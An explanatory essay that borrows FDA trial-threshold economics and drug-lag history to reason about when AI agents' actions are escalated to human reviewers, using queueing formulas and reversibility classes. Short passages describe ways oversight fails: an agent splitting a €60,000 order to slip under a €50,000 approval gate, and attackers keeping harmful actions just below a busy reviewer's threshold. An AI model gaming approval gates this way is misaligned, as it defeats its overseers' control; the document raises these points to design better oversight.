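Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the best type I error rate for 25 leading causes of death, and it was above 2.5% for 20 of them. The exceptions were prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All five have a severity below 0.07, so in the model the side effects of a useless drug are worse than the disease.

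The recommended trials rarely reject a drug that works. With 1,027 patients per arm and the usual 2.5% limit on false approvals, a pancreatic cancer trial would reject about 19% of working drugs. The looser limit cuts that to 1.2%. When the drug works, most of the remaining harm comes from delay. Waiting for the trial does 4.1% as much harm as rejecting the drug, over three times the expected harm from the 1.2% chance of rejection.

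Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation in reverse. A conventional trial, with a 2.5% type I error rate and 90% power, would be the best design for a disease that affected about 17,500 Americans and had a severity of 0.02, half that of the mildest of the 25 diseases.

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives a best type I error rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 figures are at or very near one end of each range, so the conclusion did not change.

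### Letting patients set the weights

Burden-of-disease data measure how much health people have lost, but not how much risk they would accept to regain some of it. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) took the weights from a survey that asked people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical devices that differed in extra years of life, ability to be active, complications and risk of death.

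Chaudhuri and colleagues then designed a trial for a hypothetical device. If it works, it gives patients another year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Either way, it raises the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and of complications by 10. The survey answers implied that approving a useless device would be 3.5 times as bad for a patient as rejecting a good one. With 600 patients in each arm and an even chance that the device works, the best type I error rate was 3.2%.

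The patients want a looser limit than the conventional 2.5%, even though they mind wrongful approval much more than wrongful refusal, because the conventional limit gives wrongful approval even more weight than they do. In a trial with 80% power and even odds that the device works, 2.5% is the best limit only if wrongful approval is about 4.8 times as bad as wrongful refusal.

Patients disagreed widely. For a more risk-tolerant group, who had more often received a heart device before, the best limit was 9.4%. For a risk-averse group, the regulator should reject the device without a trial, because those patients would not want it even if it worked. The regulator has to make a single decision for both groups. There is a case for following the risk-tolerant patients, because cautious patients can still decline an approved device, but refusal would take the choice away from those who want it.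 This assumes doctors explain how weak the evidence is.

The results depend heavily on how much the device is assumed to raise the complication rate. If the increase were 5 percentage points instead of 10, the best limit would be 7.7%. At 12.5 points it would be 1.3%, and at 15 points no trial would be worthwhile. Six device makers, who would benefit from looser limits, helped pay for the work. The FDA also contributed, and three of its staff are co-authors.

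### How much depends on the inputs

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a new drug has an even chance of working, to reflect uncertainty among experts. This assumption is easy to challenge. They calculate that a 60% chance would raise the best type I error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, which would let more than half of all ineffective drugs pass. Their formulas give about 11% for a drug with a 30% chance of working and about 4% for one with a 10% chance. Their model therefore supports a limit looser than 2.5% even for a drug with only a 10% chance of working, but the exact limit depends heavily on the chance assumed.

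Somebody would have to choose the starting probability for each drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA is well placed to do so because it sees confidential data from the whole industry. Companies would have a reason to argue for a high probability. Conventional trials also require such guesses. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that their designers must assume the size of the drug's effect to decide how many patients to recruit.

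Using one value for the harm from side effects, *c*₁, for all drugs is a more serious weakness. If *c*₁ were 0.14 instead of 0.07, the best type I error rate for pancreatic cancer would fall to roughly 13%. If it were 0.035, the best rate for prostate cancer would rise from 1.2% to about 2.6%, and the conventional limit would no longer look too lax. The claim that the FDA is too permissive with prostate cancer drugs thus depends on an estimate for medical treatment in general. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that results from a drug's earlier trials would give a better estimate, and say they used a common value for simplicity.

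The model also leaves out money. A drug with no side effects would have a *c*₁ of zero, so the formula would require no evidence to approve it. But patients and insurers would pay for a useless drug with money they could have spent on treatments that work.

### What applicants do when the bar falls

All these calculations take the supply of drugs as fixed, but companies decide which drugs to test based partly on the standard they have to meet. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $1 billion. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a conventional trial, so testing it would bring in $25 million on average, and the company would lose money. With a 27.9% chance of passing, the same trial would bring in $279 million on average.

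The economist Aleksey Tetenov showed in 2016 that, to deter such applications, a regulator must keep the type I error rate no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, which is 5% in this example. In later work on what they call principal-agent hypothesis testing, Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan and colleagues extended the idea to schemes in which a company's reward depends on the strength of its evidence. They design the rewards so that a company with a useless drug expects to lose money by testing it.

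The damage from weaker applications could be large. If half the drugs in trials work, a 27.9% type I error rate means that about 22% of approved drugs are useless. If easier approval attracted so many poor candidates that only 10% worked, that share would rise to about 72%.

An easier standard may also attract good drugs. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), Lo argues that approving more therapies for the worst diseases would encourage companies to develop more innovative ones. Smaller trials also cost less, which helps companies with good drugs as well as bad. The 2015 model cannot show which effect is larger. Companies also seldom know before testing that a drug is useless, so the example above probably overstates the problem.

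Tetenov's condition does not justify 2.5% for every disease either. If approval were worth only $200 million, a 25% type I error rate would be low enough to deter a company with a useless drug. But this limit depends on profit, not on how ill the patients are, and a drug for a deadly disease can be very profitable. A regulator worried about both problems could calculate both limits and use the lower one.

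### The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026

The FDA has since moved some way towards letting companies argue for a different standard. Its draft advice, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), covers trials whose main analysis is Bayesian, which means it combines the trial's results with earlier information to give a probability that the drug works. For example, the analysis of the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, included data from a previous trial of the same product.

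The company has to decide in advance how high that probability must be for the trial to succeed. According to Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, the guidance offers two general approaches. One is to choose the required probability so that the type I error rate stays within the usual limit. This approach is still the most common in large Bayesian trials, and it leaves the old standard in place.

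The other approach is to set the required probability directly, for instance at 95%, or to derive it from the benefits and harms of each decision. A company can use this approach only if the FDA agrees that the trial need not meet a type I error limit. Witold quotes a passage that allows a company to weigh the consequences of approving an ineffective drug against those of not approving an effective one, which is essentially what Montazerhodjat and Lo had proposed. But the passage is only one paragraph long, and Witold doubts that anyone could confidently design a trial from it. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) is more enthusiastic, describing the draft as the first FDA document to propose purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance.

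One of those measures is the chance that an approved drug does not work, which differs from the type I error rate. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, describes it as the "chance that a positive result turns out to be nothing". Yang and colleagues calculate it as

*αp*₀ / (*αp*₀ + (1 − *β*)*p*₁)

Limiting the type I error rate does not control the share of approved drugs that don't work, because that share also depends on what companies submit. With a 2.5% type I error rate and 90% power, about 2.7% of approved drugs are useless if half of those in trials work, but 20% are useless if only one in ten works. Gates for agents have the same base-rate problem.

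Using earlier data can reduce the number of new patients a trial needs, but it does not by itself make the FDA accept more doubt about drugs for deadly diseases. Only an agreement on the relative harms would do that, and such an agreement would raise problems of fairness. A commenter on Witold's post pointed out that the FDA would have to treat companies consistently even though its reviewers change and bring different assumptions.

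The FDA's guidance was still a draft when Yang and colleagues analysed it in March 2026, and even a final version would not bind the agency or companies. European regulators are moving more slowly. Another reader of Witold's post reported that the European Medicines Agency plans to finish its own paper on Bayesian trials in June 2028. Yang and colleagues stress that both agencies still expect companies to show they have controlled the risk of a wrong decision. The FDA's draft allows a lower standard of proof for a deadly disease, without specifying how much lower.

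### One threshold for each class of action

For AI agents, the same reasoning supports a separate threshold for each action class, a group of actions with similar stakes and reversibility. If the company with the maintenance agent had been escalating everything above a 1% risk of harm, it would raise that threshold for urgent patches and lower it for deletions without a backup. It should also expect people to respond to the change, as drug companies do. Engineers who learn that patches marked urgent are less likely to be escalated may mark more of them urgent, so the company needs to measure the base rate in each class again after changing a threshold.

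## What did the drug lag show about the cost of delay?

Montazerhodjat and Lo had to assume how much harm a longer trial does by keeping a drug from patients. Researchers had tried to measure that kind of harm four decades earlier, after a change in US law made drug approval much slower. Most of them agreed that fewer new drugs were arriving, but they argued for years over how much of the fall the law had caused.

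### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA rejected its evidence of safety within 60 days. It did not have to prove that the drug worked. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* recounts how the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 news arrived that the drug caused birth defects. There were thousands of cases abroad.

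Kelsey's delay protected Americans because evidence from other countries came in while she waited. The protection was incomplete because companies could hand out untested drugs as experiments with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, and that ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it early in pregnancy. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, put the number of American victims at 12.

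Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. These required companies to submit their animal results and a testing plan to the FDA before trying a drug on people, and then to show in well-controlled trials that it worked. They also ended automatic approval after 60 days. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna argue that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. They have a point about proof of efficacy, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. But the testing rules might have spared some of the Americans who took it as an experiment.

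Drug approval came to require much more paperwork and time. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The FDA took an average of about seven months to approve a new compound in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

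By the early 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag". Some meant that companies were developing fewer drugs, and others meant the wait for drugs already on sale abroad. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* uses the term in the second sense. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, cites a government audit that compared the United States with five other countries and found that four of them approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster.

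### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the amendments' cost. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before. About 42 a year reached the US market between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman built a model in which companies introduce more drugs as demand for medicine grows. He used measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors, fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, and projected it forward. Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that the projection was 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 between the projected and actual numbers to the amendments.

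Losing 25 drugs a year does harm only if the drugs work, so Peltzman checked whether new drugs were effective. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug would fall as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He also looked at ratings by hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

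Peltzman then valued the changes by consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's worth to its buyers exceeds its price. Seidman gives the results:

| Effect of the amendments on consumers | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | $100 million gained |
| Fewer new drugs, and less information about them | $300–400 million lost |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | $50 million lost |

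These figures give a net loss of $250 million to $350 million. Reason's *Drug Regulations*, a 1973 summary, puts the top of the range at $500 million. Peltzman compared the loss to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

The table excludes deaths and injuries. To weigh them, Peltzman compared a typical disaster with a typical breakthrough. He estimated that preventing another thalidomide would be worth about $100 million, while delaying a drug like streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion. He thought the amendments were at least as likely to cause such a delay as to prevent such a disaster. But according to Seidman, he also thought it safest to conclude that they had so far done neither. The comparison is therefore about future risks and adds nothing to the measured loss.

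### Drugs that British patients already had

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, studied particular drugs instead of totals. He compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Britain introduced considerably more new drugs than the United States between 1962 and 1971. To find out whether the extra drugs mattered, Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered the drugs important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. He also found that new drugs had done little additional harm in Britain, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

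Practolol and oxprenolol, which treat heart conditions, were two of the drugs that Americans lacked. The United States had a similar drug, propranolol, but some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate it and might have been able to take the British ones. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A comparison made in the first few years after a drug's launch can easily miss such harm.

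Companies' own choices also suggest that American patients were waiting longer. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon traced drugs discovered in American laboratories that went on sale in Britain. In 1960–62, two-thirds of them had gone on sale in the United States first. In 1972–74, only 8 of 28 had, and 12 were not on sale there at all. A shortage of scientific ideas cannot explain this, because the drugs already existed. However, Americans may have been better off without some of the 12.

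The FDA at first denied there was a problem. In 1973 it told a Senate hearing that Americans were not missing any important drug whose safety and effectiveness had been adequately shown. Seidman points out that this was nearly true by definition, since the FDA decided what counted as adequate. A year later Richard Crout, the head of its drugs bureau, accepted that some drugs sold only abroad offered real gains. He said any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards.

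But the law caused only part of the delay. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff members told Seidman that one official with the power to block them had distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The FDA reorganised, and by 1974 Wardell himself said that it had improved markedly, even though the amendments had not changed.

### Were the amendments to blame?

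Peltzman's critics pointed out that introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. His answer was that his model allowed for changes in demand, and that the relationship between demand and new drugs shifted when the amendments came in. But anything else that changed at about the same time would produce the same shift. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies so badly that fewer adventurous drugs would have appeared even if the FDA's entire staff "had gone fishing". Companies may also have used up the easiest discoveries, and better toxicity tests would have made development more expensive under any law.

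Introductions had also fallen in Britain, France and Germany, which seemed to support the idea that discoveries were running out. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain to separate this explanation from the effect of the amendments. For each country, they counted the new drugs that its own industry had discovered and introduced per million dollars of research:

| Period | United States | Britain |
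|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |

Between the first period and the last, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, as it did in Britain, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed calculations gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for over a third of the total rise in costs.

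This supports Peltzman's view that the amendments seriously damaged innovation, but not his assumption that they explain the whole decline. The estimate may be too low, because Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963 and British companies had to meet the American rules to sell in the United States. It also rests on only two years of British data from before the change.

A count of new drugs also gives a cure and a trivial variation equal weight. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, but nobody could agree on which drugs were important. In four assessments between 1971 and 1974, the FDA's own count of important drugs for 1959 ranged from 4 to 21.

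Neither side had a good measure of drug quality, but Peltzman's side could point to sales. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of the market at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced between 1967 and 1971. If only trivial drugs had disappeared, the share should have fallen less. Sales reflect what doctors prescribed, though, not whether the drugs helped patients, and Gieringer notes that worthless and even harmful patent medicines have often sold extremely well.

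The hardest objection to settle is about the value of reliable evidence. The FDA argued that if there was a lag, it came from requiring decent tests instead of relying on "subjective impression". A good trial helps doctors choose between drugs and know when not to use one. Peltzman's calculation doesn't count this benefit separately. It even includes a loss of information, because the amendments restricted what companies could claim in advertising.

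Peltzman could reply that if trials had taught doctors anything useful, doctors would have made fewer mistakes with new drugs, and those drugs would have kept their sales better after 1962. Mulligan reports that sales did not hold up better. This is reasonable evidence if doctors paid attention to trials, but weak evidence if they mostly followed the companies' marketing, as many supporters of the amendments believed.

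In 1972, James Jondrow, another economist, came to the opposite conclusion from Peltzman. He found that the benefits of requiring proof of efficacy exceeded the cost of the extra tests, but Gieringer points out that Jondrow left out the cost of delay. An economist working for a government review panel thought the evidence was too weak for any firm judgement about the amendments' overall effect on consumers. That seems right about Peltzman's figure of 5% to 10%. The evidence that some useful drugs came late is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on guessing how many drugs there should have been.

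### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply, and in return the FDA aims to decide within a set time, typically six to ten months. Congress renewed the act in 1997 and 2002, as Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues note in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*. The fees pay for more reviewers, which shortens the wait without changing the evidence a company must provide.

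Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (one life-year is an extra year of life for one person). They estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost because of drugs that companies submitted under the act and later withdrew for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the act and assumed that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

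The bound was probably far too low because it undercounted deaths from one drug, Vioxx. This arthritis painkiller went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. In the published version of the study, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues put the deaths from Vioxx at 1,349. They relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, but most harm from drugs goes unreported. In 2005 David Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of Californians who took Vioxx with those of people on similar painkillers. Their results imply between 39,000 and 62,000 deaths across the country. At 16 lost years per death, the study's figure, the deaths from Vioxx alone amount to 630,000 to a million lost life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of what the act had gained.

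An FDA official dismissed Graham's numbers as the product of a model built on assumptions. Even if the numbers are right, they do not prove that the act did more harm than good, because a slower FDA might also have approved Vioxx, only later. The act would then be responsible only for the extra months of sales. Graham's numbers do show that an estimate of the benefits of speed can depend almost entirely on one rare mistake.

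### Generic drugs and pandemic vaccines

Generic drugs are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. They make a useful test case because patients have already taken the original for years, so waiting reveals little about whether the drug works. US law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic, but in 2015 the median approval took 42 months. This delay costs patients money. Mulligan cites FDA figures in which a lone generic sells for only 6% less than the branded drug, but the discount is 48% when two generics are on the market.

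Fees did not solve the problem at first. Congress introduced them for generics in 2012, and over the next three years the median wait rose from 32 months to 42. Approvals sped up only after 2017, when a new FDA commissioner was determined to increase competition and a new law required the agency to give priority to drugs with few competitors. Average monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73.

To value the change, Mulligan weighed the benefit of cheaper drugs against the expense of getting each generic approved and the weaker incentive to invent drugs that will soon face competition. In this model, the first generic does slightly more harm than good, and the second and third bring the largest gains. The overall benefit from 2012 to 2020 was worth about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. Faster approval was probably not the only reason drug prices fell. They dropped 1.5% relative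 to other prices in the two years when approvals were fastest, but 5.1% in the next two, when approvals slowed to 61 a month.

Mulligan's other case is the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna had made its first batch for trials by 7 February 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Mulligan used two methods to calculate what a six-month delay would cost the United States, and the simpler one counts only deaths. At 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90% of them would save 225,000 people in six months. Mulligan valued each life at $2.1 million, a low figure because many of those who died were old and in poor health. The total cost is about $470 billion.

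The second method also counts the work, schooling and other activity that people give up to avoid infection. If the vaccine raised private production by 5% and halved deaths, the same delay would cost $1.1 trillion. The estimates range from $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion, depending mostly on how much activity Mulligan assumes the vaccine would restore.

This estimate is for a hypothetical six months, not for the harm the FDA's caution caused in 2020. Part of the time between February and December went into running the trials that showed the vaccines worked and preparing to make them in bulk. Without those trials, fewer people might have agreed to be vaccinated. Mulligan accepts that rushed approvals could damage the FDA's reputation, but leaves that damage for future research.

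Mulligan also argues that people who cannot get an approved product often turn to something untested. During the pandemic, for example, school districts closed classrooms, and a fifth of adults skipped or postponed medical appointments for serious problems. When a gate is slow, users of AI agents may similarly switch it off or run the agent's commands themselves. A cost-benefit calculation that assumes they will wait overstates the gate's benefits.

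### Three losses under one name

Danzon and Keuffel list three costs of regulating which drugs may be sold: the resources it uses up, the drugs that never appear, and the delay of those that do. "Drug lag" can refer to any of them, and each has a counterpart for AI agents:

| Loss | In drug regulation | For an AI agent | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Good drugs reach patients late | Good actions wait for approval | Record when each action is proposed and decided |
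| Absence | Companies never develop some drugs | People never give the agent some tasks | Compare with similar people under a looser gate |
| Resources | Trials, paperwork and official reviews | Reviewers' time | Record the hours spent |

The harm from lateness is the easiest to quantify. Gieringer's rule is that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year leads to 1,000 more deaths. He estimated, partly from conversations with medical experts, that new drugs had lowered the annual death rate by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people between 1960 and 1977. In a population of 200 million, if all of those drugs had arrived a year late, about 66,000 to 136,000 more people would have died over the whole period. This gives a sense of scale, but nobody has shown that all of the drugs were a year late.

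The drugs that never appeared are harder to count, so Peltzman needed a model. They never appeared partly because compliance was expensive. Gieringer describes "orphan drugs", which might help patients but would earn less than their approval would cost. Faster reviews do little for such drugs if the trials remain just as expensive. Similarly, hiring more reviewers for an AI agent shortens the queue, but it may not bring back a user who gave up because every task needed five separate approvals.

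Each month, delays to the maintenance agent's 300 sound patches cost $12,000, at $40 a patch, and reviews cost $1,500, at $5 a patch. If the engineers also installed another 50 patches by hand because they found the approvals tedious, at an extra $200 each, the company would lose a further $10,000 a month that didn't appear in the gate's records. If those 50 were the patches that used to wait longest, the average wait would fall and the gate would seem to have improved. To tell whether it really had, the company would have to track how many tasks people give the agent as well as how long its actions wait.

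The original calculation covered only patches that the agent proposed, and *K*, the cost of escalating a good action, was $45. Spreading the extra $10,000 over the 300 patches raises *K* to about $78, which also raises the threshold from 0.5% to 0.8%. A company that ignores the tasks people keep from the agent will therefore send too many actions to review.

Comparing the months before and after a change can give a misleading estimate of that loss, as it did with the 1962 amendments. Companies often tighten a gate because something has gone wrong, and the engineers would probably have trusted the agent less after the incident even if the gate had stayed the same. A better comparison is with a similar team that heard about the incident but kept its old gate.

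## How long does asking a person take, and when is that too long?

The maintenance agent's patches have so far waited an average of ten hours, however many of them the gate escalated. In practice the wait depends on how many there are, because they all queue for the same reviewers. Besanson estimates it with a standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

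Here *W* is the average wait before a reviewer starts on a case, *λ* is the number of cases that arrive each hour, *μ* is the number one reviewer can finish in an hour, and *c* is the number of reviewers. *P* is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives. *P* depends on the load, *λ*/(*cμ*), which is the share of the reviewers' time spent on cases. With one reviewer, *P* equals the load.

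A single reviewer who averages five minutes a case can finish 12 an hour. If six cases arrive each hour, the load is 50% and the average wait is 0.5 / (12 − 6) hours, or 5 minutes. The average wait rises to 45 minutes at 10.8 cases an hour (a 90% load) and 95 minutes at 11.4 (a 95% load). At 12 or more cases an hour, the queue grows without limit.

Small changes in what the gate escalates can therefore change the wait greatly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied several escalation rules to records of 1,209 ordinary tasks by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule meant to catch only severe actions would have required approval 1,087 times. A broader rule, which also covered data leaving the system, would have required it 1,904 times. If the broader rule kept one reviewer at 90% load, the narrower one would cut the load to 51% and the average wait from 45 minutes to about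 5. But in 29 other runs, where an attack had worked and the researchers could trace it to a particular action, the narrower rule would have escalated only 9 of those actions, while the broader one would have escalated all 29.

Hiring a second reviewer to share the queue would also help, cutting the 45-minute wait to just over one minute, though each reviewer would be idle more than half the time. Besanson suggests telling the agent what the gate stops, so that it proposes fewer such actions, and thinks that halving the requests can help a saturated queue more than extra staff. With one reviewer at 90% load, halving the requests cuts the wait to about four minutes, so a second reviewer would be faster but more expensive. Fewer requests are a good sign only if the agent has changed its plans. If a gate holds purchases above €50,000, an agent can also send fewer requests by splitting a €60,000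 order in two.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that the reviewer is always at work. The maintenance agent's 300 sound patches would take only 25 hours a month to review, so they could not cause a ten-hour average wait on their own. The reviewer probably has other duties and goes home at night. In that case, adding a second reviewer would shorten the wait a lot if that person worked the night shift, but barely at all if they worked the same shift as the first.

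### One more case delays all the others

When the queue is long, escalating an action does harm mainly by delaying everything behind it. The table adds that delay to the calculation for a routine patch, assuming a perfect reviewer and, as before, a cost of $4 for each hour that a sound patch waits. The cost of a review, *r*, includes the extra delay because it occurs whether or not the escalated patch is sound.

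| Load | Average wait | Waiting that one more case adds for others | Escalate a routine patch above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.11% |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 7.5 hours | 0.43% |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 32 hours | 1.4% |

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, account for this effect with a threshold that depends on the length of the queue. In their model, each task arrives with a risk score, and a controller either lets the AI handle it or sends it to a person. The controller should escalate when the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the fee for a review plus the expected loss from the future delay that one more case will cause. They prove that the best threshold never falls as the queue gets longer. Reviewers can look at marginal cases when the queue is empty, but should receive only the riskiest new ones when forty cases are waiting.

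The AI's reliability can also drift, for instance if a supplier starts shipping worse patches. The same risk score then means more danger, which is a reason to escalate more, but a lasting drift will also fill the queue, which is a reason to escalate less. Wang and Rachev have to assume that the first effect is larger to prove that the threshold should fall. They think this is typical where an error does far more harm than a delay.

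Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation team that received more posts than it could review. The best fixed threshold had a loss of 58.4 on their scale, compared with 27.0 for one that followed the queue and 26.1 for one that followed both the queue and the drift. The rates of severe errors were 41%, 4.7% and 2.5% respectively. These figures need caution because the paper is inconsistent in two places. Wang and Rachev blame the fixed threshold for massive queues, yet they report an average queue of only 0.22 cases for it, the shortest of the three. They also give five reviewers a combined capacity of 7.5 tasks a minute, but each can handle only 1.2, for a total of 6.

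Their result about capacity doesn't depend on the simulation. Some actions are too risky to run without review, however long the queue is. If those alone arrive faster, on average, than the reviewers can handle them, then under any threshold either the queue grows forever or dangerous actions run without review. Staying within that limit doesn't guarantee prompt answers. Suppose our reviewer, who can finish 12 cases an hour, must review 8 an hour in normal times and 20 during drift, which occurs a fifth of the time. The average is 10.4 an hour, so the queue is stable in the long run. But five hours of drift would leave 40 extra cases waiting, and the last of them would wait more than three hours.

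Organisations can also limit the load directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, to keep reviews substantive. If requests double every year and the hours stay the same, reviewers who see every request today will see only an eighth of requests in three years.

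### Why a busy reviewer checks less

So far each review has taken five minutes on average, but a reviewer with a long queue can choose to spend less time on each case. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that this can be rational even for someone who never gets tired or careless.

In their model, a reviewer glances at a piece of AI output and estimates the probability, *p*, that it contains an error. A closer check reduces the remaining risk at a steady rate, *κ*. An error that escapes does harm *H*, and each hour of checking costs *θ*, because everyone else in the queue has to wait. A closer check is worthwhile only if *p* is above

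*θ* / (*κH*)

and the best time to spend on it is then ln(*κHp*/*θ*)/*κ*. A longer queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer skips more outputs and spends less time on the rest. In one worked example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky outputs more common. The congestion that followed tripled *θ* and raised the threshold from 11% to 33%. An output with a 25% chance of error would have received a check before the change but not after it, so scrutiny fell just as risky work became more common.

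An attacker could exploit the threshold by keeping a harmful action just below it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding some random checks to make the reviewer less predictable.

Skipping checks also saves less time than it seems to, because some of the errors that escape come back as work for the same people. Repairs are rare but long, and uneven work makes queues longer. For one reviewer, the average wait is

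*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*

where *ρ* is the load, *m* the average time per case, and *v* the variance of those times divided by the square of their average. Besanson's formula is the special case in which *v* is 1. Suppose instead that 95% of cases take 2 minutes and the other 5% take 62. The average is still five minutes, but at 90% load the wait is almost three hours instead of 45 minutes.

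Rework increases both the reviewer's workload and the variation in how long cases take. If one case in 200 came back to our reviewer and took an hour to repair, the average time per case would rise by only 18 seconds, but the wait would grow from 45 minutes to about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo use the formula to show how AI help can reduce the average time per task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of the drafts return for rework. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the time saved has the larger effect and AI shortens the wait. These figures are calculations, not measurements of real teams. To check them, a company would have to record how long the rare, difficult cases take, which Bartolucci and Vivo consider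 the hardest part to measure.

### The reversibility window

A 45-minute wait for a person's answer may be harmless for one action and make the answer useless for another. Besanson compares the wait with the action's reversibility window. This is the time left to undo an action that has already run, or the time in which an answer can still help if the action is awaiting approval. The window for an urgent patch, for example, closes when an attacker gets in.

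Besanson calls an escalation too slow if the average wait exceeds the window, but requests can still miss the window when the average is shorter. In Besanson's purchasing example, an order waits up to ten minutes for a manager. If one manager takes five minutes per order and orders arrive at half the rate the manager can handle, the average wait is no more than five minutes, but about 10% of orders would run out of time before the manager looked at them. If orders arrived at 90% of the rate the manager can handle, about 22% would. A company should track the share of requests that miss the window as well as the average wait.

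Setting an oversight threshold also requires knowing how long an action can still be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes: those with no effect, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can make up for at a known cost, those that need outside help to repair, and those that nobody can reverse. Undoing an action exactly requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

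A clean undo can become impossible as soon as someone builds on an agent's change, even if the backup lasts for months. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, if someone had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. Merging the two versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph, but left the conflict for a person to settle if both edits were on the same line. In another test, the agent had created a database table and someone had since added a row. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the row.

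Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. Claude judged each action from its record alone, without seeing what other people did afterwards, so the true share may be higher.

### What if nobody answers in time?

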